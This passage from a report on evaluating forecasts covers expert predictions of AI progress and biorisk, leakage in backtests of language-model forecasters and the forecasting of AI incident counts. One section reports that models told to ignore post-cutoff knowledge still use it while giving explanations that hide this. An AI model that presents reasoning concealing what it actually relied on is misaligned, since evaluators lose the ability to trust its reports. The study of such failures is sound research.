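| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. But the forecasters were not pessimistic about all technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

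By the time of the grading, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. On those, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than the trend rule. The 38 questions also covered energy and weapons, where many things changed slowly or not at all, so this result doesn't show that the simple rules forecast AI better than people do.

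### Test scores and laboratory work

Two studies of AI and biology found forecasting errors in opposite directions. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. Most participants expected that an AI model would first match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

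This error mattered because the experts' risk estimate depended on how AI did on the test. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. A policymaker who relied on the expected date would have used 0.3% when AI had already met the condition for 1.5%.

The other study was about practical help from AI in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks.

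| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

These percentages correspond to about five successful novices without AI and four with it. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI. But the median forecast of 27% would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group, so it was clearly too high. Forecasters also overestimated how many novices would succeed without AI, so part of their error was unrelated to AI.

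The forecasting errors in the two studies suggest that an AI model can do well on virologists' questions long before it helps a beginner do the work. After seeing the result of Active Site's trial, the median forecaster expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated it with 2026 models. The two studies surveyed different people, so the errors don't show that anyone held inconsistent views.

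### Scenarios and public predictions

The best-known detailed forecast of rapid progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in early 2026, estimates that progress on quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The project later revised this estimate to about 75%. Changes that the scenario places two years after publication would take about 37 months at a steady 65% of the predicted pace, or 32 months at 75%.

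The overall figure depends heavily on how the authors graded each part. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained why uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up work on AI, got a grade of only 17%. The graders had compared a new estimate for February 2026 with their original estimate from April 2025, but they had since changed their minds about how large the uplift was. The low grade therefore mostly reflects that change, and to a lesser extent how fast uplift was growing. Revenue was already ahead of the scenario, but the graders averaged it with company valuations, which lowered the combined grade to 80%.

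The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines from a model that now uses uplift and revenue. The model's original version relied on METR's time horizons.

*2025 in AI predictions* grades twelve short public predictions about 2025, nine of which were too bold. In 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, which the post judges false in any meaningful sense. The post also warns that people who expect impressive progress soon are more likely to make notable predictions.

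The annual State of AI Report has a longer record, although it is also self-graded. The 2026 edition reports that 33 of its 69 graded predictions since 2018 came true in full and 13 came true in part (State of AI Report, 2026). It attributes many of the misses to timing. In 2018, for example, the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US trade war with China within a year, but chips only became central to US export controls by 2022. The predictions have no probabilities attached, so their calibration can't be measured. The report also favours bold predictions over safe ones, so getting 48% fully right could reflect considerable skill.

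### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a large panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 forecast by solving five, about three more than the median expert had expected for 2026.

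The panel's forecast for time horizons also soon looked low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panelists' predictions of the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year had happened in less than three weeks.

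The experts' median will probably be too low by December. METR's November update put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 7.6 times as long as its 80% horizon, and the same ratio would give GPT-6 Astra an 80% horizon of just over 5 hours. This estimate is rough because the ratio may differ between models.

In January 2026, Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, predicted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the longest 50% horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Bettors on Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, a small play-money market, expected a shorter horizon. In early February, they gave a 34% chance of more than 24 hours and a 14% chance of more than 40.

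Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In another Planned Obsolescence post (2026), Cotra withdrew her forecast as much too low and guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. She noted that the model could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. She also argued that months-long projects usually consist of smaller tasks, so an agent that can reliably do two weeks of work might keep going on much longer projects.

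Cotra may have overcorrected. If 40 hours is still the longest reported horizon at the end of December, her January forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7, and her revised guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. The comparison is imperfect because METR has changed its tasks, and because her revised guess was about the true horizon, which she doubted METR could measure.

### Do forecasters underestimate AI?

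Most expert forecasts of benchmark scores have been too low since 2021, sometimes by a wide margin. But some forecasts have been too high, and the apparent size of the bias depends on which forecasters, questions and results researchers choose.

Some groups of forecasters tend to give lower numbers than others, so the choice of forecasters matters. In Steinhardt's experiment and the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were less optimistic about AI than experts, and less accurate because progress was fast. In the laboratory study, they also gave lower numbers than virologists, but were more accurate because few novices succeeded. These results do not show which group has better judgement about AI. The gap had narrowed by spring 2026, when superforecasters and experts predicted almost the same 80% horizon for the end of the year. Superforecasters also expected models to reach eight hours in 2028,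 two years before the experts' median date.

Benchmark scores are more likely to land far above a forecast than far below it. Researchers usually introduce a benchmark when models still do badly on it, and the record score can rise but not fall. A forecast of little progress can therefore be 50 points too low but only a few points too high. Of the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, only SWE-bench Verified had a median forecast that was too high. Its record score was already closer to the maximum than the others were, which left less room for it to exceed the forecast.

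Grading forecasts early can also exaggerate the bias. Suppose experts expect two milestones in 2030, but one arrives in 2025 and the other in 2035. In 2026, a researcher can report that the experts' forecast for the first was five years too late, but can't yet know that their forecast for the second was too early. The gold medal in mathematics and the virology test both came ahead of most forecasts, so researchers could grade those forecasts early. Similarly, Cotra revisited her forecast ten months before it was due because it already looked too low.

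The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because it set the same deadline for every question in advance. On average across its five benchmarks, the median forecast was for a rise 90% as large as the actual one. That is a small underestimate, but the respondents were unusually confident of rapid progress, and a broader sample of experts would probably have given lower forecasts. Raising every AI forecast to correct for underestimation would have improved the 2022 experts' forecasts but made the laboratory forecasts worse.

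## Replaying past questions with language-model forecasters

Language models are much quicker to test than human forecasters, because they can answer thousands of past questions in a day. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that search for evidence before they answer. A typical agent took five or six minutes per question, and the most expensive one cost 55 cents per question. At that price, running all 1,417 questions costs about $780. A tester can then change the instructions and run the same questions again the next day.

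The danger is leakage. A model trained in 2026 can name the winner of the 2024 US election from memory.

### How answers leak into a replay

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes several ways that later information can reach a model, the most obvious being its training data. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff for most models to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and responded that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers' prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model gave the correct date of the meeting, 15 November. This may have been a lucky guess, because newspapers had reported in October that a meeting was planned.

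Knowledge from after a model's stated cutoff can also enter through users' ratings of answers, which developers collect after the main training, or through the developer's standing instructions to the model. Anthropic's instructions for a Claude model with a November 2024 cutoff reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. A model's release date is therefore a safer limit than its stated cutoff, provided the tester also checks the instructions.

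Search engines also leak later information because their date filters are unreliable. A page can keep its original date while its text or sidebar changes. The researchers searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the dates to January–September 2024. One result, dated January, mentioned the prize, even though the committee didn't announce it until October.

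Search rankings can also leak later information, even if every page is old and unedited. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 prominently ranks the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. This would give a forecaster replaying 2018 a strong hint about which institution in the city would matter.

Some testers filter out search results that contain later information. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a forum review, reports that AIA Forecaster's developers measured leakage in 1.65% of search results. The agents in Liptay and colleagues' tests each looked at 50 to 300 search snippets per question. If leaks were spread evenly at that rate, an agent that looked at 50 results would see at least one leak on more than half of its questions. Real leaks probably cluster on a few questions, and many don't give away the answer, so testers should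 report the share of questions affected. Filtering can also remove a page that was misleading before its author updated it, which spares the forecaster a mistake it might have made at the time.

A forecaster can sometimes deduce the answer from the fact that the tester is asking, even if neither its training data nor a search engine reveals it. *Pitfalls* calls this logical leakage. In 2021, people could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster that knows a tester is grading it in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no. Likewise, if a set contains only questions resolved by January 2024, the answer to "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" must be yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known set had this flaw, and at least 10% in another. Testers can avoid logical leakage by keeping only questions for which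 they could have confirmed either answer by the test date.

Questions written from news reports have a related problem, because journalists mostly report things that happened. One dataset asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a forecaster that recognises the style can guess yes. To measure how much the wording reveals the answer, the researchers trained a small 2021 language model on such questions without giving it any news. It got up to 80% right on questions with four options, where random guessing gets 25%. On yes-or-no questions, where random guessing gets 50%, it got only 55% right on those from the forecasting site Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold, another forecasting site.

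### Telling a model to forget

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything it knows from after the chosen date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this with nine models on 470 Metaculus questions and found that it did not work. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on questions resolved before and after their knowledge cutoffs. But this comparison can mislead if the older questions were easier.

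Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, avoid that problem by giving a model the same data under two different dates. They give the model the current US interest rate, inflation and economic growth, and ask for a forecast one year ahead. They also tell it not to use any other knowledge from after a cutoff date, such as 15 May 2002. One version of the prompt gives today's date as 15 May 2005, when the figures were true. The other has the same figures and cutoff but gives today's date as 15 February 2030. A model that follows the instructions should give the same range of forecasts in both versions.

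They ran each version 100 times for each of 80 quarterly dates between 2005 and 2025, using three leading open-weight models of 2025: Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. No model passed the test for interest rates, inflation or growth. The differences were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008, all three models gave lower forecasts under the true date than under the fake one.

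The models' explanations often didn't reveal the problem. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a reasonable economic argument that the 2008 figures pointed to a recession, which looked suspicious only when compared with its 2030 forecasts. Even if an explanation doesn't mention later events, the model may still have used its knowledge of them.

A second test lets the model use information up to the forecast date, as most replays do. All three models failed again, but part of the reason may be legitimate. A model forecasting from May 2021 has information about the pandemic, while one forecasting from 2030 has no information about recent events. Eliseev and Seleznev call this context bias. It can make a replay overstate a model's forecasting skill even if no outcome leaks, because the model has far more information about the circumstances of a past date than it will have about the months after its release.

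A model might also fail these tests because it reacts to the date itself. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by trying other fake dates up to 2035, and for most of them the forecasts changed much less than they had between the real and original fake dates. A model could also pass while using later knowledge, if it used that knowledge in both versions.

A more thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before the chosen date. FutureSearch mentions the AI researcher Owain Evans's proposal to train a model on data up to 2019 and see whether it can predict events such as COVID-19. But Eliseev and Seleznev point out that training is expensive and that the models researchers have built this way are far smaller than the leading ones. Backtesting these smaller models therefore shows little about how well the leading ones forecast.

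### Freezing the web

FutureSearch instead saves the evidence while the questions are still open. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. When FutureSearch writes a question, its software agents collect everything they can find on the subject, typically 10,000 to 20,000 web pages, mostly news. Once the outcome is known, a tester can ask a model the same question and let it search only the saved pages.

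The first edition had 299 questions. The second, which Liptay and colleagues published in April 2026, has 1,417 questions, each with about 10,100 saved pages. FutureSearch asked these questions in October 2025 and resolved them in December. The table compares each model's Brier score when it searched the saved pages with its score when it could not search but received summaries of research on the live web.

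| Model | Searching the saved pages | Given summaries of live research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

The table offers an indirect check on the archive. If the saved pages revealed outcomes, models that searched them should have done much better than models given the summaries FutureSearch had prepared for its original forecasts, but only Claude Opus 4.6 did. Liptay and colleagues attribute this to its skill at research, which is plausible because the other models had the same pages and gained little or nothing. Wildman and colleagues also reported that results from the first edition were comparable to forecasts made with the live internet on questions that were still open.

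The archive does not remove every leak. FutureSearch's search tool sends each query to a live search engine and then drops any page that isn't in the archive (FutureSearch, 2026). The text of the pages is frozen, but the ranking still comes from today's web, so the problem with the "wuhan" search remains. An older or simpler ranking method would fix this, but might find worse evidence.

An archive also cannot remove what a model learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7 has a training cutoff of January 2026, after the questions in the second edition had resolved, and Liptay and colleagues found that it appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025. The questions were therefore unsuitable for one of the models available when the paper came out, even though they were only six months old.

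FutureSearch's third edition has 2,386 questions from late April and May 2026. Claude Opus 5 has a May 2026 cutoff, so FutureSearch checked it for leakage. The model could not name the winners of any of five events from that May, such as the Kentucky Derby. Its lead over other models was no larger on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff, and it was not unusually certain of its answers. FutureSearch found no sign that outcomes had leaked, but it accepts that fresher knowledge of the news may have helped the model search. This is another case of context bias, and it affects the whole ranking because the models' cutoffs range from June 2025 to May 2026.

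Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120 on this edition and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.135, but FutureSearch ran Claude at a very high effort setting and GPT-6 Astra at a low one. FutureSearch also built the test, and its own system, which combines several agents' forecasts, came first with 0.116.

Liptay and colleagues say that the second edition can detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score, but this can only be true for forecasters that make similar errors. The 95% interval for the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran from 0.002 to 0.021, so a gap below about 0.01 could have been chance. The third edition has the same limitation despite its extra questions. FutureSearch's system leads Claude Opus 5 by 0.005, and Claude Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by the same amount, but only the first lead is statistically significant, probably because FutureSearch's system uses Claude Opus 5's forecasts.

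### Replaying prediction markets

Prediction markets supply past questions, and the market price on the chosen date serves as a human forecast to beat. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen et al., 2026) replayed 216 markets from the betting site Polymarket. Models could search an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, and the database blocked anything written after the forecast date. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine open-weight models. The best, Qwen3-32B, improved from 0.234 to 0.179.

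The choice of markets probably exaggerates this benefit. Ye and colleagues used an automated check to rate how strongly earlier Reddit posts supported the actual outcome, and kept only markets with strong evidence. This tends to exclude markets where relevant Reddit posts were missing or misleading, which a forecaster could not have known in advance to avoid.

They also chose about equal numbers of markets that ended in yes and no, although 83% of the original markets ended in no. Someone who answered 17% every time would score 0.14 on the original mix and 0.35 on the balanced one, so these scores are a poor measure of accuracy on ordinary markets.

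Searching Reddit helped most on sports questions and did the most harm on entertainment questions. Many of the entertainment questions were about whether a song would top the charts, and the models wrongly treated fans' excitement as evidence. On technology and AI questions, searching changed answers from right to wrong five more times than from wrong to right, summed over eight models. That difference is too small to show that Reddit is a bad source for AI forecasts, but it gives no reason to think Reddit is a good one.

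*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) automates question writing, so testers can replace a question set whenever a new model makes it unusable. The first set has 287 questions, and models can use an archive and live search results screened to remove later information. The best three agents scored slightly better than Polymarket on the 54 questions linked to its markets. That is too few questions to establish a lead, and a few leaks through the screening could produce one this small.

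### Comparing replays with live tests

ForecastBench is a live test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Some questions come from prediction markets, and software generates others from databases of things such as conflicts and share prices. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench scores are adjusted for difficulty and run from 0 to 100, and an uninformed guess gets 50.

In April 2026, superforecasters still led the overall ForecastBench ranking and scored 80.3 on market questions, against 75.8 for the best AI system, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, and that Cassi's system ranked above them on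 market questions. In early November, FutureSearch's page listed "model-4" in first place overall with 69.5 and FutureSearch's best entry in 19th place of 506 with 67.6.

"Indistinguishable" means only that the data cannot rule out equal accuracy. The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this comparison with a human baseline from 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute agrees that the estimate grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

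A live test also cannot stop a model from copying people's forecasts. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared their scores with the price's own score. By 11 August, 442 entrants had scored worse than the price they were given, and none had beaten it by more than chance could explain among so many entrants. *Pitfalls* proposes giving every forecaster the market price and scoring only how much they improve on it, which would also work in replays.

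The live results give a reason to doubt earlier claims based on replays. In a backtest on two rounds of ForecastBench, AIA Forecaster scored 0.108, slightly better than the superforecasters' median of 0.111. But superforecasters were ahead of every AI system in the live ranking the following April. The systems and questions differed, so this doesn't prove that leakage inflated the backtest. AIA Forecaster's own live trial had only 64 markets, too few to tell whether it did.

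### Human hindsight

People who replay past cases have a similar problem. Once they know how a case ended, they find the warning signs obvious and tend to blame the forecaster for missing them.

One of Liptay and colleagues' questions was whether a Nigerian university union would declare a nationwide strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. The union had just begun a two-week warning strike, and its president said the next phase would be total. Claude Opus 4.6 put the probability at 72%. The union suspended the warning strike, and in December it signed an agreement with the government. A reviewer who knows the outcome will easily notice that the union's leaders had also said they would meet later to decide when to begin an indefinite strike.

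To reduce hindsight, Liptay and colleagues compared the forecast with one from their more accurate system, which did not know the outcome either. That system put the probability at 30% and cited progress in the negotiations, so the evidence for a lower forecast was available at the time. But the researchers used the outcomes to select their cases, taking the least accurate forecasts and those furthest behind the better system's. If the strike had gone ahead, 72% would have looked accurate and nobody would have reviewed it. Even among the 130 questions selected, human experts found serious reasoning errors in only 24.

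The same difficulty arises when a company asks its staff whether they would have delayed a past AI launch. The best evidence is what they wrote down before the launch. If there is no such record, the company could give disguised versions of past cases to people who did not follow them at the time, then ask whether they recognised any.

### Forecasting AI with an AI model

When a language model forecasts AI events, information about the outcomes can leak in some additional ways. Its training data probably includes a lot of text about AI, including the benchmark scores of models released shortly before it. Hiding the dates may not help, because a model trained on text about a benchmark can guess the date from the best score so far.

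A model's own name and abilities can also leak information about outcomes, even if the model can search only an archive of old web pages. Suppose a tester replays the start of 2024 and asks whether OpenAI will release GPT-5 within two years. A model whose instructions identify it as GPT-5.4 can infer that GPT-5 came out at some point. Similarly, a model that easily solves a benchmark's tasks can infer that AI systems learned to solve them.

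Testers could adapt the fake-date test to look for such leaks. They could give a model a series of unnamed benchmark scores, once with the true dates and once with all the dates moved several years into the future. A purely statistical forecaster would give the same forecast both times, so if the true dates produced more accurate forecasts, the model would probably be using outcomes from its training data.

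Questions written with hindsight will favour the launches, records and accidents that people remember. A tester can avoid this by asking the same questions on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything happened. For example, the tester could ask, for every benchmark on a list, whether the best score will rise by 10 points in the next three months. Choosing past incidents fairly is harder because there is no comparable list to start from.

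Many AI questions also depend on how fast the field advances. Suppose that two thirds of a set of questions resolve yes in a fast year and one third in a slow year, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be. (This adapts a coin-tossing example from *Pitfalls*.) A forecaster who reflects this uncertainty by always saying 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 in either year. One who always says 67% scores 0.22 in a fast year and 0.33 in a slow one. If many models are tested on questions from a fast year, one that always predicts rapid progress may come first. This is another reason to use a rolling-origin test, with questions that cover different periods.

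The period a replay can cover is getting shorter because, as *Pitfalls* points out, developers now release models sooner after their training cutoffs and replace them sooner. FutureSearch estimates that a replay with current models can cover only a few months, and that going back a year or more would require an older generation of models and a drastic loss of quality. A replay can therefore test how well today's best model forecasts benchmark scores a quarter ahead, but its forecasts a year ahead have to be tested live. For serious AI incidents, even a quarter may provide too few cases to score.

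## Testing forecasts of AI incidents

Databases record several hundred AI incidents a year, which is enough to test forecasts of the total. Serious incidents are much rarer, so testers have to backtest forecasts against each one separately.

### How an event becomes a count

Most work on incident totals uses the AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether to accept it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) quotes the editors' definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The database's editing guide adds that the event must be specific, that it would not have happened without the AI, and that the harm must go beyond ordinary friction.

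*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) introduced the AI Incident Database's system, in which editors give each incident one number and file every report about it under that number. In October 2025 the database held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. Forecasters should count incidents rather than reports, because a single crash can produce dozens of articles. The editors' guide includes a warning against mistaking a later lawsuit or correction for a new event.

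The rules for what counts as an AI incident change over time. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as "adaptive", with a rule set that grows as editors meet new cases. Four years after the database opened, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) still treated what is and isn't an AI incident as a foundational question.

Another database can give a very different total. The OECD runs a monitor that uses language models to pick incidents out of the news in many languages. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the monitor recorded an average of 326 incidents a month over the six months to January 2026, almost as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Some of the difference is double counting. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so an incident that returns to the news a week later may be counted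 again.

### What a count mixes together

The number of recorded incidents $N$ is roughly a product of three things:

$$N = E \times h \times r$$

Here $E$ is exposure (how much people use AI systems), $h$ is the number of harmful events per unit of use, and $r$ is the share of those events that reach the database. If $N$ rises by half, people may be using AI more, AI may have become more dangerous, or journalists and editors may be recording a larger share of the harmful events.

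The share of AI incidents that gets recorded depends on press attention and a small number of volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues expect the database to include a shocking chatbot answer in the United States but miss a biased credit-scoring system in a non-English-speaking country. They report that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. According to one analysis of the data, a single person compiled half the reports. If that person stopped contributing for a while, the number of recorded incidents might fall even though AI had become no safer.

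Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for conversations in which a chatbot encourages a US user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or fails to discourage them.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching incidents in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Separate cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
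| Harmful share of conversations about self-harm | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

A forecaster who correctly predicted the sixfold rise in the first row could still wrongly conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to each user. The estimates in the last two rows are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. Allowing for this uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues give a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell.

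Self-driving cars allow a better check, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The database recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12. Shifting the database's counts by two months to allow for slow reporting raised it to 0.20, which could still be due to chance.

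The comparison is somewhat unfair because the database's series includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas with a human supervisor. But the two sources also show different trends for a single company. After Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, its reported collisions fell to almost zero. Its incidents in the database rose slightly over the next six months because the suspension received heavy news coverage.

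### A simple rule that got 2025 right

The AI Incident Database recorded 149 incidents for 2023 and 233 for 2024, an increase of 56.4%. A forecast that assumed the same percentage growth would have been 364 for 2025, and one that assumed no change would have been 233. The *AI Index Report 2026* gives the 2025 total as 362.

The near-perfect match was partly luck. Even if 364 had been the correct expected number, random variation in independent incidents would typically have moved the total by about 15. The rule would also have worked a year earlier. Incidents rose by 52%, from 98 in 2022 to 149 in 2023, and repeating that growth gives 227 for 2024, which is 6 below the actual count.

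Two successes are stronger evidence than one, but both come from the same three years of steady growth. They don't show which factor in the product above was growing, or when the growth will end, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

Stanford HAI warns that its printed totals may not match the current ones, because the database keeps adding incidents to past years. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which republishes the totals, adds that they are probably undercounts. If late reports raise the 2025 total to 400, the constant-growth forecast will have been 9% too low. The same rule predicts about 562 incidents for 2026, which anyone can check next year.

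### A forecast for 2030

The winning team at a 2025 AI forecasting hackathon used the same database to forecast incidents up to 2030. The team fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts of independent events, to the yearly totals. In simplified form, the expected number of incidents $\lambda_t$ in year $t$ is

$$\log \lambda_t = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\, t-2021)$$

The last term lets growth speed up after 2021. A second model divided the total among seven kinds of risk. Simulations produced the forecast ranges. The median forecast for 2030 was 1,902 incidents, with a 90% interval from about 1,250 to 2,500. The team described this as 6 to 11 times as many incidents as in 2025.

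The team tested the model by fitting it to the years before 2022, 2023 and 2024 in turn, each time predicting the next year's total. The baseline was the average total of the previous three years, scaled up by recent growth.

| Year | Recorded incidents | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 11 | 55 |
| Average | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

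The baseline was closer in two of the three years, and the model was closer on average only because of 2024. The baseline was also weak. Repeating the previous year's growth rate would have missed the 2024 total by 12, almost the same miss as the model's.

The test also used information that forecasters would not have had at the time. The model has a speed-up in growth after 2021 built in, which nobody forecasting 2022 could have known about. The team used the 2025 version of the database, which includes earlier incidents that editors added long afterwards. The model could also hardly have forecast a decline, because the team adjusted its output to stop totals from falling.

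The intervals are even less reliable. The team widened them until they contained all three test results, so those results aren't evidence that the intervals are well calibrated. The widths of these one-year intervals averaged about 1.7 times the number they surrounded. The interval for 2030 should be proportionally wider, but its width is only about 0.7 times its median, if the team measured both in the same way.

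The forecast of a 6- to 11-fold increase starts from 215 incidents, which the team describes as the 2025 total after correcting for the incomplete year. The figure is more likely a mislabelled 2024 total, because the team also gives 215 as its total for 2024, and its median forecast for 2025 was 302. Stanford HAI's total for 2024 is 233, and the team may have left out incidents that had no risk label yet. If 215 was instead the corrected estimate for 2025, the correction was poor, because the recorded total is now 362, which is 68% higher. Late reports could explain much of that gap. Measured from 362, the same forecast is an increase of 3.5 to 7 times.

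The team's median forecast of 302 incidents for 2025 was 17% too low, even though the team had data for part of the year. A forecast that assumed a constant growth rate was much more accurate, but if that rate continued, there would be about 3,300 incidents in 2030, far above the team's interval for that year.

### A better test of incident counts

The database's director, McGregor (2026), asked for more work of this kind in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST. The talk lists hindcasting, nowcasting and forecasting as topics for the agency but contains no design for a hindcast. Its concrete proposal is to build measures for nowcasting, which means estimating the current number of incidents before all the reports have arrived. McGregor called this possible but "also super hard".

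Weekly snapshots of the database go back to March 2021, so testers already have the most important material for a hindcast. They could run a rolling-origin test with a cutoff at the end of each quarter, using only that date's snapshot to forecast the next quarter's incidents. They could then check each forecast against the snapshot from one year after the forecast quarter ended. By December 2026 this would give 18 tests, compared with the hackathon team's three.

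At each cutoff, the forecaster first has to correct the latest figures for late reports. If past snapshots contained only 60% of a quarter's eventual incidents when the quarter ended, a new quarter with 60 incidents will probably reach 100. Each kind of incident needs its own correction because reporting delays differ. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days for self-driving cars, while half of recent deepfake incidents reached the database within a day.

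In a good test, forecasters would also predict use and harm per use separately. Suppose a forecaster expects robotaxis to drive 20 million miles with 2 incidents per million, for a total of 40. The robotaxis actually drive 30 million miles with 1.2 incidents per million, for a total of 36. Her total is nearly right only because two large errors mostly cancel out. The tester must not give her the actual mileage in advance.

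Good measures of use are rare outside transport. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, which is a better measure of interest in the tools than of how often people misuse them. After adjusting incident counts for this measure, they found a lasting rise in deepfake risk from March 2022, although raw counts didn't surge until 2023. Like the acceleration in Epoch's capability index, this rise may have been much harder to detect at the time.

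Incidents should be forecast separately by severity, because a rise in embarrassing chatbot answers could hide a fall in deaths. The ratings Abraham and colleagues used are unsuitable for this because they measure impact on national security. None of the 75 self-driving incidents has the highest rating, although some were fatal crashes. A scale based on injuries and financial losses would work better. The tester should compare the forecast for each severity class with forecasts of no change and of constant growth.

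### Replaying a single incident

A serious incident may have no close precedents to count. A tester can still ask what probability a careful forecaster would have given it:

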